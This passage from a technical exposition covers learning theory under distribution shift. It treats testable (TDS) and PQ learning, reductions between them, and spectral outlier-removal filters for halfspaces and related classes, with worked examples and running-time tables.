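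An ordinary learner can ignore the inputs that the second rule labels +1, because they have almost no probability under P. In TDS learning, however, Q can put all its probability on these inputs. This lower bound is on the number of samples, so it doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power.

A similar construction works under a Gaussian P for *convex sets*, meaning rules that label the inputs inside some convex set +1. In high dimensions, almost all of P lies in a thin shell about √d from the origin. The first rule uses a ball just inside the shell, and this ball contains less than 1% of P. The second rule adds a narrow spike from the ball to each point of S. The spikes almost certainly miss every training point, but they contain nearly all of Q. The lower bound is again 2^(0.04d) samples, compared with a running time of about 2^√d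 without shift.

For both classes, TDS learning is harder than even agnostic learning, which can be done in time about 2^√d. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, agnostic learning is probably harder. Realizable TDS learning takes time d^O(log(1/ε)), while researchers believe that agnostic learning takes d^Ω(1/ε²).

### Rejecting a test set because of a few distant points

Moment matching can reject a test set over a change that hardly matters. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian, and Q is the same except that 0.1% of its mass has moved to a distance of 100 along one axis. The second moment along that axis is now

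$$0.999\cdot 1+0.001\cdot 100^2\approx 11$$

instead of 1, so the learner rejects. But the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 0.001, so the moved points can add at most 0.001 to the error of any hypothesis. Higher moments react even more strongly, and the fourth rises from 3 to about 100,000. In a test set of a million points, a single faulty record at a distance of 1,000 is enough to double the second moment.

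The tolerance in the proof is also very small, because errors in many moments can add up. With ten coordinates, k = 2, ε = 0.1 and polynomial coefficients of at most 1, each moment must match to within 10⁻¹¹. Estimating an average to that precision takes on the order of 10²² test points. According to Goel and colleagues, moment matching can reject a Q whose total variation distance from P is only ε/d^O(k).

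The disagreement test is less sensitive to distant points because it counts them instead of averaging their powers. Moving 0.1% of the points changes the share of uncertain ones by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the earlier example with ten coordinates, that share would rise from about 0.2% to at most 0.3%, far below the 7.5% limit.

For homogeneous halfspaces, changes of scale also don't affect the disagreement test. If every coordinate of the test data is half as large as in training, each second moment falls from 1 to 0.25, so moment matching rejects the test set. But halving a point's coordinates doesn't move it across a boundary through the origin, so the labels and the share of uncertain points stay the same, and the disagreement test accepts.

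## Can either kind of rejection be turned into the other?

A PQ learner accepts or rejects each test point separately, while a TDS learner accepts or rejects the whole test set. Counting the points that a PQ learner's selector rejects is enough to decide on the whole set. In a preprint from May 2026, Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner that works for every P can also be turned into a PQ learner, with only a polynomial increase in running time. This is surprising because a TDS learner's rejection doesn't show which points caused it.

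### Counting the refused points

Suppose a PQ learner limits its selective error to γ and its rejection rate under P to η, and we want a whole-set test that tolerates a shift of θ. Let ε be a small allowance for sampling error. The construction works as follows:

1. Split the test sample into two parts. Run the PQ learner on the training examples and the first part to get h and g.
2. Measure the share of the second part that g rejects.
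3. If this share exceeds η + θ + ε/2, reject the whole test set. Otherwise output h and use it on every input, ignoring g.

The second part must be fresh because the learner used the first part to choose g, so the share of the first part that g rejects may differ from the share it rejects under Q.

If P and Q are within total variation distance θ, then g rejects at most an η + θ fraction of Q, by the earlier bound on test rejections. With enough fresh points, the measured fraction exceeds this bound by at most ε/2, so the test accepts, as tolerant TDS learning requires.

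Now suppose the test accepts. The measured share is at most η + θ + ε/2, so the true share is at most η + θ + ε. Any point that h mislabels is either one that g accepts or one that g rejects, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x),\,g(x)=1]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)=0]\;\le\;\gamma+\eta+\theta+\varepsilon .$$

With γ = η = 0.02, θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the test rejects if g abstains on more than 7.5% of the fresh points, and an accepted h is wrong on at most 10% of Q. The tolerance θ accounts for half of that 10%. With about 92,000 unlabeled fresh points, the chance of a misleading count is below 1% for each of the two conditions.

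The count also gives a bound on h's error without a fixed θ. If g refuses 3% of the fresh points, h is wrong on at most 2% + 3% + 0.5% = 5.5% of Q, however far Q is from P. This bound counts every refused point as an error, so it can overestimate h's error when h would have labelled many of them correctly.

Klivans and colleagues proved the case θ = 0 in 2024. They run the PQ learner with both limits set to a quarter of the target error, and reject the whole test set if g rejects a fraction of test points greater than a third of the target error. Their construction and the tolerant version both pass P and Q to the PQ learner unchanged, so they work for any fixed P as well as for learners that must handle every P.

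TDS learning is therefore never much harder than PQ learning, and PQ learners can be turned into TDS learners. For example, the PQ learner for parities gives a polynomial-time TDS learner for parities under every P.

Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, from TDS learning to PQ learning. For example, the earlier bound of 2^(0.04d) samples for TDS learning of monotone functions under a uniform P also applies, approximately, to a PQ learner with both limits at 2.5%. Otherwise, one could count the PQ learner's refusals to build a TDS learner that uses fewer samples than the bound requires.

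### From a verdict on 1,000 inputs to a verdict on one

The opposite conversion starts with a TDS learner that works for every P, with error limit ε and failure probability 1%. If it reliably accepts, the PQ learner can use the TDS learner's hypothesis on every test point, so the rejection rate is zero and the selective error is at most ε.

If an algorithm that accepts or rejects whole test sets often rejects samples from Q, its decisions give some information about how Q differs from P, because it would accept a sample from P at least 99% of the time. Klivans and colleagues extract this information with a *hybrid argument*, which turns one sample into another by replacing one input at a time.

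Suppose the learner receives batches of m = 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of batches from P but only 19% of batches from Q. Suppose we start with a batch drawn entirely from P and replace its inputs one by one with inputs from Q. The acceptance probability falls by 80 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.08 percentage points.

The batches just before and just after this replacement differ in a single position, so we can use the learner to test a single input x. We put x in this position, fill the earlier positions with inputs from Q and the later ones with inputs from P, and run the TDS learner. We count "accept" as a vote that x came from P and "reject" as a vote that it came from Q. The probability of a vote for P is at least 0.0008 higher when x came from P than when it came from Q. This difference is called the *advantage*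 of the one-input test, or weak distinguisher. In general, the advantage is of order 1/m.

A simple learner shows how this can single out the unusual points. Suppose 10% of Q and none of P lies in a new cluster, and the learner rejects a batch of 1,000 inputs if more than 50 are in the cluster. It accepts every batch from P and rejects nearly every batch from Q, which contains about 100 such inputs. If we add x to a filling of 999 inputs with exactly 50 in the cluster, the learner rejects the batch exactly when x is in the cluster, so we can use its decision on the batch to accept or reject x. Such a filling is easy to find by trial, since about 6% of random fillings with 500 inputs from Q contain exactly 50 from the cluster.

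The actual conversion treats the TDS learner as a black box, so it has to search. It first finds a labelled training sample for which the learner accepts batches from P noticeably more often than batches from Q. Then, for each position in the batch, it tries many random fillings of the other positions and uses fresh inputs from P and Q to measure how well each combination distinguishes the two distributions. This takes no test labels, because the algorithm only needs to know whether each input came from P or Q, and it drew the inputs itself.

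The advantage can be much smaller than in these examples. The proof has to cover a learner that rejects only 2% of batches from Q and 1% of batches from P. For m = 1,000, each replacement lowers the rejection rate by an average of 0.001 percentage points.

### Why AdaBoost gets stuck

A distinguisher with such a small advantage is too weak to use as a selector, so the next step is to combine many of them by boosting. After each round, AdaBoost, a widely used boosting algorithm, gives more weight to the inputs that the distinguishers have misclassified, then searches for a new distinguisher on the reweighted inputs. The final output is a weighted vote of the distinguishers.

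In this case, each round would run the TDS learner on reweighted distributions P′ and Q′. As long as the learner rejects, the hybrid argument gives another distinguisher. But if the learner accepts, it returns a hypothesis that is accurate under Q′, which may be very different from Q.

For example, suppose 90% of Q lies in a cluster that the early distinguishers usually classify as test data. AdaBoost keeps lowering the cluster's weight, which may eventually fall to only 1% of Q′. With ε = 0.02, the learner can then accept with a hypothesis that is wrong on the entire cluster, because its error is only 1% under Q′, even though it is 90% under Q. AdaBoost can't continue, because an acceptance gives it no new distinguisher, and the vote so far may be too inaccurate to use as a selector.

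### Sorting the inputs into regions

Klivans and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the inputs into regions instead of reweighting them. If the TDS learner accepts when run on only the inputs in some region, its hypothesis is accurate on the test inputs in that region. The algorithm can use the hypothesis there and continue on the other regions.

The regions come from an adaptation of *martingale boosting*, which Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. Each input moves down through a *branching program*, a triangular grid with one node on the first level, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. Most nodes have their own weak distinguisher. The input moves down to the right if the distinguisher votes for P, and down to the left if it votes for Q. Different routes can lead to the same node, which keeps the grid small. Twenty levels contain 210 nodes, whereas a tree that kept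 every sequence of votes separate would have over a million.

Inputs from P drift to the right and inputs from Q drift to the left. With an advantage of 0.001, each move is almost a coin flip, but the drift grows in proportion to the number of levels T, while the random spread grows only as √T. After about 2.7 million levels, about 95% of inputs from P are in the right half and about 95% of those from Q are in the left half. In general, T must be of order m² log(1/ε).

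The early distinguishers may misclassify some inputs from Q as coming from P and keep moving them right. At the nodes on the right, the algorithm builds a new distinguisher using only the inputs that arrive there. On average, that distinguisher again moves the inputs from Q to the left.

The votes also have to be balanced. If a distinguisher votes for P on 90.05% of inputs from P and 89.95% of inputs from Q, nearly everything moves right. The algorithm fixes this by keeping each vote with probability 5/9 and otherwise sending the input left. About 50.03% of inputs from P and 49.97% of inputs from Q then move right. This reduces the advantage by a little under half but makes the two groups drift in opposite directions.

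The algorithm builds the grid from the top down. At each node it considers P and Q restricted to the inputs that reach the node, and does one of the following:

- If almost no inputs from P arrive, it stops there and rejects all inputs at this node.
- If almost no inputs from Q arrive, it stops there and gives an arbitrary answer.
- If the TDS learner accepts in at least about 95% of runs, it stops there and uses the learner's hypotheses.
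- Otherwise, it turns the learner's rejections into a weak distinguisher and sends the inputs on to the next level.

If the learner still rejects at a node on the last level, the algorithm gives an arbitrary answer there when the node is in the right half and rejects all inputs there when the node is in the left half.

The 95% threshold matters because a learner that rarely accepts can be sound even if most of the hypotheses it accepts are bad. If the learner accepts in 95% of runs and fails in at most 1%, nearly all accepted hypotheses are good.

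### The selector and its two guarantees

Inputs stop in three kinds of region. In a *learned* region R, the TDS learner accepts and gives a hypothesis h_R. A *test-heavy* region contains far more of Q than of P, and a *training-heavy* region contains far more of P than of Q. Klivans and colleagues outline the proof for a simplified case in which P(R) ≤ ε · Q(R) for every test-heavy region and Q(R) ≤ ε · P(R) for every training-heavy one, where P(R) and Q(R) are the probabilities of R under P and Q.

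The selector g rejects the inputs in test-heavy regions and accepts all others. The hypothesis h answers h_R(x) if x is in a learned region R, and 1 if x is in a training-heavy region. The rejection rate under P is then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0]=\sum_{R\text{ test-heavy}}P(R)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{R\text{ test-heavy}}Q(R)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

For the selective error, each h_R is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs in its region. In training-heavy regions every answer could be wrong, but these regions contain little of Q:

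$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x),\,g(x)=1]\;\le\;\sum_{R\text{ learned}}\varepsilon\,Q(R)+\sum_{R\text{ training-heavy}}\varepsilon\,P(R)\;\le\;2\varepsilon .$$

In an example with ε = 0.02, a hospital's test set contains familiar scans and a large new cluster, and the hospital has retired a scanner that produced some of the training data.

| Region | Share of P | Share of Q | What the PQ learner does |
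|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scans (learned) | 97% | 59.97% | answers with h_R |
| New cluster (test-heavy) | 0.5% | 40% | rejects |
| Retired scanner (training-heavy) | 2.5% | 0.03% | always answers 1 |

The selector rejects 0.5% of P. The selective error is at most 0.03% plus 2% of 59.97%, or about 1.23%. A TDS learner may reject this whole test set, but the PQ learner built from that learner answers on 60% of the scans.

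The full proof has slightly larger constants. Its terms add up to a rejection rate of at most 2ε and a selective error of at most 6ε, so guaranteeing a selective error of at most 2% requires a TDS learner with an error limit of about 0.33%.

Most of the 6ε comes from learned regions, where the algorithm can't rely on a single run of the TDS learner. Each run has a 1% chance of failing, and with up to about T²/2 nodes, at least one failure would be almost certain. The algorithm can't pick the best of several hypotheses without test labels, so it takes their majority vote.

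Klivans and colleagues (2024) show why this works. A hypothesis is good if its error is at most ε, and we assume each run gives a good one with probability at least 0.9. A test input is difficult if more than a third of good hypotheses get it wrong. Each good hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, so at most a fraction 3ε of the inputs are difficult. On any other input, a run gives the correct label with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so the majority vote of enough runs is almost always right. Errors on these inputs add at most another ε, so the total error is at most 4ε.

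### What the conversion costs

Counting refused points takes one run of the PQ learner and some extra unlabelled test points. Building a PQ learner from a TDS learner takes many more calls, to the TDS learner, and many more additional samples. Klivans and colleagues prove that both numbers are polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), but the powers are large.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the grid has m² levels and up to m⁴ nodes. To find the distinguisher for one node, the algorithm may try m positions with m random fillings each and test every filling on m² inputs, which takes m⁴ runs of the TDS learner. Over all nodes, this comes to m⁸ runs, not counting the runs needed to bring inputs to the nodes. For a close variant, the paper states a running time of about m⁶ times that of the TDS learner, which is a factor of a billion billion when m = 1,000.

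Collecting inputs at a node is also slow. The algorithm keeps working on a node as long as a fraction of order ε/T² of both P and Q reaches it, so collecting a single input there can take on the order of T²/ε draws.

The finished PQ learner is slow too. Its selector has to contain the TDS learner's code, because each node on an input's route runs it again. With millions of levels, checking one new scan could take millions of runs. The distinguishers and the balancing step also use random choices, so the selector may accept a scan one time and reject it the next. The result therefore helps show which classes have polynomial-time learners, but it isn't a practical way to build one.

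### What follows for learners that must work for every P

Kalai and Kanade had already shown that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning. Together with the new conversion, this means that if the learner must work for every P, a class has a polynomial-time learner in all three models (TDS, PQ and reliable learning) or in none. Parities therefore have such a learner in all three.

Before this result, researchers knew only that TDS learning was no harder than PQ learning. It seemed possible that TDS learning was much easier, because a TDS learner may reject a whole test set over a small difference. Nobody knew whether halfspaces had an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary P. The equivalence makes such a learner unlikely, because the barriers to PQ learning of halfspaces and conjunctions (learning intersections of halfspaces and DNF formulas, respectively) now apply to TDS learning too.

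As in PQ learning, assuming a margin doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, the conjunction that requires all of d = 100 bits to be 1 is a halfspace that labels an input 1 if its bits sum to more than 99.5. Every sum is at least 0.5 away from this threshold, so after we add the constant coordinate and scale everything to length 1, every input has a margin of at least about 0.0005. For general d, the smallest margin is about 1/(2d^1.5), which shrinks only polynomially. A TDS learner whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/margin would therefore be efficient for conjunctions, which the DNF barrier makes unlikely.

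If these problems are as hard as researchers believe, the fast TDS learners for halfspaces need the assumption that P is Gaussian or some substitute for it, such as membership queries. Counting refused points turns the PQ learner that uses membership queries into a TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every P.

### Why the equivalence doesn't cover a fixed P

The conversion runs the TDS learner on P restricted to the inputs that reach a node, so it can't use a learner that works only when P is Gaussian. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian on a line and only the positive inputs reach a node. Their mean is about 0.80 instead of 0, so a learner that checks for Gaussian moments would reject them even if P and Q were identical at this node. The hybrid argument would then fail, because it requires the learner to accept batches from P more often than batches from Q.

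Klivans and colleagues point out that other assumptions about P do still hold at each node. If a property of individual inputs holds with probability 1 under P, the inputs at each node have it too. For example, if all inputs lie within distance 10 of the origin, or all have a margin of at least 0.0005, the same is true of the inputs at each node. The conversion therefore also works for a TDS learner that handles every P with such a property, which extends the hardness result to halfspaces with a margin.

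Properties of the distribution as a whole generally don't hold for just the inputs that reach a node. For example, two independent fair bits are no longer independent if only inputs with at least one 1 reach the node. Each bit is then 1 with probability 2/3, so independence would require both to be 1 with probability 4/9, but the actual probability is 1/3.

Counting refused points works for any fixed P, so PQ learning can't be much easier than TDS learning for that P, but it could be harder. A TDS learner for Gaussian P can reject the test set as soon as it looks non-Gaussian, but a PQ learner has to remove the unusual points and continue with the rest, which may not look Gaussian either.

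Klivans and colleagues write that nobody has proved a separation between the two models for a fixed P. Their example of a possible gap is constant-depth circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. When P is uniform over bit strings, these circuits have an efficient TDS learner, but they knew of no efficient PQ learner. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, from the same month, reports an exponential improvement in PQ learning of these circuits, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

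Goel and colleagues' running times for Gaussian P don't settle the question either. For halfspaces in the realizable setting, their PQ learner and their tolerant TDS learner both take time d^O(log(1/ε)). In the agnostic setting, the PQ learner takes d^Õ(1/ε⁴) and the TDS learner takes d^Õ(1/ε²). These are upper bounds, so a better PQ algorithm could remove the difference. The two models provably differ in how much error they must allow when labels are imperfect, but that difference holds even with unlimited computing time.

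## How can points be rejected efficiently when the training distribution is known?

The barriers to PQ learning of halfspaces apply when P can be any distribution. If P is Gaussian, the disagreement region gives a fast selector for homogeneous halfspaces. But for general halfspaces, Goel and colleagues report that every earlier PQ learner took time exponential in some power of d, even when P was Gaussian.

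Their 2024 paper gives PQ learners for halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and logic formulas. For fixed limits on errors and rejections, the learners run in time polynomial in d. The selector comes from *spectral outlier removal*, which rejects test points where some low-degree polynomial takes unusually large values. Labels are +1 and −1, as in the whole-set tests.

### Why not make the moments match?

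One could try to turn moment matching into a selector by removing test points until the moments of the remaining points match those of P. But nobody knows how to efficiently find the right points to remove, and the selector might also have to reject a large part of P.

For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, P is a standard Gaussian, and Q is a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The second moment is 1 under P and 0.25 under Q. A selector can raise the second moment under Q only by rejecting points near zero. Rejecting every x with |x| < 0.76 raises it to 1, but also rejects about 55% of P.

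These rejections would be pointless. The density of Q is nowhere more than twice that of P, so the average of any squared polynomial is at most twice as large under Q as under P. If two polynomials are close under P, they are also close under Q. Trouble comes only from moments that are too large, so Goel and colleagues replace moment matching with a one-sided condition. For some constant K and every polynomial p of degree at most k,

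$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[p(x)^2\,g(x)\right]\;\le\;K\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[p(x)^2\right].$$

The selector g is 1 on accepted points and 0 on rejected ones, so rejected points add nothing to the left side. Rejecting another point never raises the left side for any polynomial. A learner can therefore reject points to meet the condition for one polynomial at a time, without violating it for polynomials it has already handled.

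### The filter

Call a polynomial *normalised* if the average of its square under P is 1. The filter takes a degree k, a small number ε and a number α between 0 and 1, along with equally large samples from P and Q. Apart from small allowances for sampling error, it works as follows:

1. Reject every input where the square of some normalised polynomial exceeds B = 4d^(3k)/ε.
2. Find the normalised polynomial p whose square has the largest average over the test set, counting rejected points as 0.
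3. If this average is at most 50/α, stop.
4. Otherwise, look at the test points that are still accepted and have p(x)² > τ. Find the smallest τ for which their share of the test set is at least 10/α times the probability of p(x)² > τ under P.
5. Reject every input with p(x)² > τ, and return to step 2.

The finished selector consists of the cap B and the polynomials and thresholds from all the rounds. It accepts a new input if it passes every check.

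Step 2 can be solved with linear algebra, even though it searches over infinitely many polynomials. The average of p(x)² over the test set and its average under P are both quadratic functions of p's coefficients, so the coefficients that maximize the ratio of the first to the second can be found from the leading eigenvector of a matrix. For k = 1 and a standard Gaussian P, this essentially means finding the direction in which the test points are most spread out, as in principal component analysis. A polynomial of degree k has on the order of d^k coefficients, so the search takes time polynomial in d^k.

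Like the filter, Rejectron looks for regions with many test points and few training points. Rejectron searches among the rules in C, and this search can be NP-hard. The filter searches among polynomials instead and uses neither C nor the training labels.

### One round in ten dimensions

Let d = 10, k = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and ignore sampling error. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian, and 95% of Q is the same Gaussian while the other 5% is split equally between the points 300 and −300 on the first axis.

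The cap B is 400,000. For k = 1, the largest squared value a normalised polynomial can take at x is 1 plus the squared length of x. The cap therefore rejects only points more than about 632 from the origin, and the outliers, which are closer than that, pass step 1.

The worst polynomial is the first coordinate, p(x) = x₁. The average of its square over the test set is

$$0.95\cdot 1+0.05\cdot 300^2\approx 4{,}501,$$

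and the limit is 50/α = 100, so the filter has to cut. Write q for the probability under P that |x₁| exceeds some value t. The test set has a share of 0.05 + 0.95q beyond t, and step 4 requires this to be at least 20q. This holds when q is at most 0.05/19.05, or about 0.26%, which puts the cut at |x₁| = 3.01.

The filter rejects all of the outliers and 0.26% of P, or 5.25% of the test set in total. The average of x₁² falls to about 0.92, every other normalised polynomial has an average square below 1, and the filter stops. Moment matching would have rejected the whole test set.

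A cut at |x₁| = 100 would have removed the same outliers while rejecting almost none of P. The filter cuts as low as the ratio in step 4 allows because the proof requires the average to fall substantially in each round.

The filter can miss closer outliers. If they were at 30 and −30, the average of x₁² would be about 46, and the filter would accept everything. With k = 2, the filter would catch them, because the square of the normalised polynomial (x₁² − 1)/√2 is about 404,000 at these points. Even if they make up only 5% of the test set, they raise the average of that square to about 20,000.

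The filter can also reject points that are easy to label. Suppose the true rule is the sign of x₁. The training data then leave no real doubt about the labels at 300 and −300, and a selector based on the disagreement region would accept both points. The filter rejects them because it does not use the labels.

### What the filter guarantees

Goel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selector satisfies two conditions:

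$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[p(x)^2\,g(x)\right]\le\frac{200}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[p(x)^2\right]\quad\text{for every polynomial }p\text{ of degree at most }k,$$

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)=0]\le\alpha\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

A smaller α means fewer rejections under P but a weaker limit on the polynomials. In the example, the total variation distance is 0.05, so the theorem allows the filter to reject up to 3% of P, about eleven times the share it actually rejects. The distance never exceeds 1, so the filter rejects at most α + ε/2 of P even when P and Q don't overlap.

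The theorem requires P to be *tame*, meaning that low-degree polynomials rarely take very large values under P. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and uniform bit strings are tame. The filter estimates everything from samples, so it doesn't need a formula for P. Its running time is polynomial in (kd)^k, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The algorithm rejects few points under P because each round rejects at least 10/α times as much of the test set as of P. Ignoring the cap and sampling error, the total rejection rate under P is at most α/10 times the rate under Q. The rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. Together, these inequalities bound the rejection rate under P by about α/9 times that distance. The theorem's α and ε/2 allow for the cap and sampling error.

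**A suitable threshold always exists.** The average of p(x)² equals the area under the curve that shows, for each τ, how often p(x)² exceeds τ. Under P this area is 1, because p is normalised. If the share of test points above τ were less than 10/α times the probability under P for every τ, the average over the test set would be less than 10/α. But the filter reaches step 4 only when the average is above 50/α, so the ratio of test share to probability must be at least 10/α for some τ. By the same argument, the average after the cut is at most 10/α, because the ratio below the chosen τ is too small to add more than that and no accepted points remain above it.

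The loop has to end because each round rejects at least one test point. But it could take as many rounds as there are test points, and a selector with that many thresholds could overfit the test sample. Goel and colleagues therefore bound the number of rounds by a quantity that doesn't depend on the sample size. They take a full set of normalised polynomials that are uncorrelated under P and add up the averages of their squares over the accepted test points. The example has eleven such polynomials: the constant 1 and the ten coordinates.

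In each round, the worst polynomial accounts for at least an eleventh of this sum, and the cut removes at least four fifths of that share, so the sum shrinks by at least 7%. The cap limits the sum to 400,000 at the start, and the loop stops when the sum drops to 100, if not earlier. This takes at most 110 rounds, even with billions of test points. In general, the number of rounds is of order k · d^k · log(Bd).

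In this small example, the proof's allowance for sampling error would become negligible only with on the order of 10²⁰ test points. The theorem is therefore little guide to how the filter would perform on a data set of ordinary size.

Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart had already used a similar filter in 2018 to clean training sets that an adversary had partly corrupted. Their analysis assumes that only a limited fraction of the points are outliers, and their limit on the polynomials gets weaker as the degree grows. This analysis is not good enough for PQ learning, where all of Q may be outliers and a smaller error limit requires a higher degree.

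Goel and colleagues also prove a version for a single batch in which an adversary has replaced some of the points. The filter then rejects at most α untouched points for every replaced one, plus up to an ε/2 fraction of the batch. In the realizable setting, this result extends their PQ learners to the transductive model.

### From the filter to a classifier

The filter supplies only the selector, so Goel and colleagues learn the hypothesis h separately. As with moment matching, they fit a polynomial p̂ of degree at most k to the training labels by least squares and use its sign as h, but here they also limit the size of p̂'s coefficients. To get a PQ learner with rejection rate η, they set both α and the filter's ε to η/2, which keeps the rejection rate under P to at most 3η/4.

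The proof that h makes few errors on accepted points uses the same L2 sandwiching argument as moment matching. With p_down and p_up as the polynomials that sandwich the true rule f, the argument gives

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x),\,g(x)=1]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2 g\right]+2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[(p_{\text{down}}-\hat p)^2 g\right].$$

Both terms on the right contain the square of a polynomial of degree at most k. The filter guarantees that each average is at most 200/α = 400/η times the corresponding average under P.

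Under P, both averages are small. Let β be the average of (p_up − p_down)². In the realizable setting, the average squared distance between f and p_down is at most β, and p̂ fits the labels at least as well as p_down. If we ignore sampling error, the average of (p_down − p̂)² is then at most 4β. Together, these bounds give a selective error of at most 4,000β/η.

For a selective error and a rejection rate of 2% each, β has to be about 10⁻⁷. If all the moments had matched exactly, the same calculation would have given an error of at most 10β, so β = 0.002 would have been enough. The learner pays for the one-sided condition with a much tighter sandwich, and a tighter sandwich usually requires polynomials of higher degree. (If no rule fits both sets of labels, the error limit also grows by a term of order λ/η.)

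### Halfspaces

This method works for halfspaces, but sandwiching a halfspace tightly requires polynomials of very high degree. Goel and colleagues use a faster algorithm for the realizable setting with a Gaussian P. It first counts the training examples with each label.

If both labels are reasonably common, the learner can recover the halfspace. It estimates the direction of the normal vector w by averaging the training inputs multiplied by their labels, much as the learner with membership queries does. It then picks the offset with the fewest training errors. The selector rejects the disagreement region, as in the homogeneous case.

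This fails when the boundary is far from the origin. The average of the labelled inputs has length 0.108 when the boundary is at distance 2, but only about 0.000003 when it is at distance 5. The random error in each coordinate is about 1/√n for n examples, so at distance 5 the learner would need well over 10¹¹ examples to detect the direction of w.

In such cases the learner always answers with the common label, as in the whole-set test, and the selector has to ensure that few accepted points lie beyond the unknown boundary. The filter does this without knowing w, because (w · x)^k is a polynomial of degree k for every w. If the boundary is at distance t, Markov's inequality and the filter's guarantee with α = ε/2 give

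$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\,|w\cdot x|\ge t,\;g(x)=1]\;\le\;\frac{400}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[(w\cdot x)^{2k}\right]}{t^{2k}}.$$

For example, when ε = 0.01 and t = 10, choosing k = 2 makes the average on the right 3 and the bound 12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With k = 5, the average is 945 and the bound is about 0.004, which is below ε. The whole-set test needed only the fourth moment for the same boundary, because matching moments avoids the factor of 400/ε. In general, a degree of order log(1/ε) is enough, so the learner runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

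### Running times

Goel and colleagues obtain the following running times when the limits on selective error and rejection rate are both ε. The last column is for tolerant whole-set tests built with the same filter.

| Class | P | PQ learning | Tolerant TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
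| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Formulas of size s and depth ℓ | uniform bits | d^O(√s · log(s/ε)^(5ℓ/2)) | d^O(√s · log(s/ε)^(5ℓ/2)) |

Except in the first row, the algorithms also work in the agnostic setting.

The exponents for general halfspaces differ because the two learners need different values of β. Sandwiching a halfspace with an average squared gap of β requires a degree of about 1/β². A PQ learner must keep its rejection rate under P below η however large the shift is, so it sets α to about η. The filter can then magnify the gap by a factor of order 1/η, so β must be of order εη. When η = ε, β is of order ε² and the degree is about 1/ε⁴.

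A whole-set test can use α = 1 because the filter rejects little of P when the shift is small, and the test is allowed to reject the whole test set when the shift is large. The filter then magnifies the gap only by a constant factor, so β can be of order ε and the degree is about 1/ε². For decision trees, the difference disappears up to a constant factor because the degree depends only on the logarithm of the gap, and log(1/ε²) is twice log(1/ε).

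These bounds are polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but many are too large to be practical. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, and no computer could carry out d^10,000 steps. Allowing more rejections helps, since the exponent for halfspaces is really about 1/(εη)², but with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5 it is about 400, which is still impractical. The results for small decision trees and for halfspaces in the realizable setting are much closer to practical.

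### Sandwiches of lower degree

The filter works for any class with L2 sandwiching polynomials of low degree, so better polynomials immediately give faster PQ learners. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, construct such polynomials for rules that depend on only a few directions of the input space. They compare degrees under a Gaussian P, with the gap fixed at 0.1:

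| Class | Earlier degree | New degree |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | O(ℓ⁶) | Õ(ℓ³) |
| Any function of ℓ halfspaces | exponential in ℓ | Õ(ℓ⁵) |
| Convex sets in ℓ dimensions | no bound known | Õ(ℓ⁵) |
| Sign of a degree-q polynomial in ℓ dimensions | at least doubly exponential in q | Õ(q⁶ℓ⁵) |

The earlier bound in the last row doesn't depend on ℓ, so it can still be better than the new one when q is small and ℓ is large, but it covers only L1 sandwiching. The new bound is the first for L2 sandwiching of these rules, and it gives the first nontrivial PQ learner for them when q and ℓ are small compared with d.

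The older construction for functions of halfspaces approximated each halfspace separately with a polynomial in one variable. It then combined these polynomials along a decision tree, which can have 2^ℓ leaves. The new one works in all ℓ dimensions at once. It requires a *smooth boundary*, meaning that the probability of landing within distance ρ of the rule's boundary is at most proportional to ρ. To build the upper polynomial, the proof goes through these steps:

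1. Replace the jump at the boundary with a ramp of width ρ that lies on or above the rule everywhere. For the rule on a line that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, a ramp from −0.1 to 0 differs from the rule on only about 4% of a standard Gaussian.
2. Approximate the ramp by a polynomial inside a large ball. This is possible with a moderate degree because the ramp has a limited slope.
3. Add a small constant and a second polynomial that is tiny in the inner half of the ball and enormous outside the ball. The sum then stays above the rule even where the approximation from step 2 breaks down.

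The mirror image of this construction gives the lower polynomial. The gap stays small on average because a Gaussian rarely produces points outside the ball. The proof also covers other distributions if the probability of extreme values falls faster than exponentially in every direction and the boundaries are still smooth.

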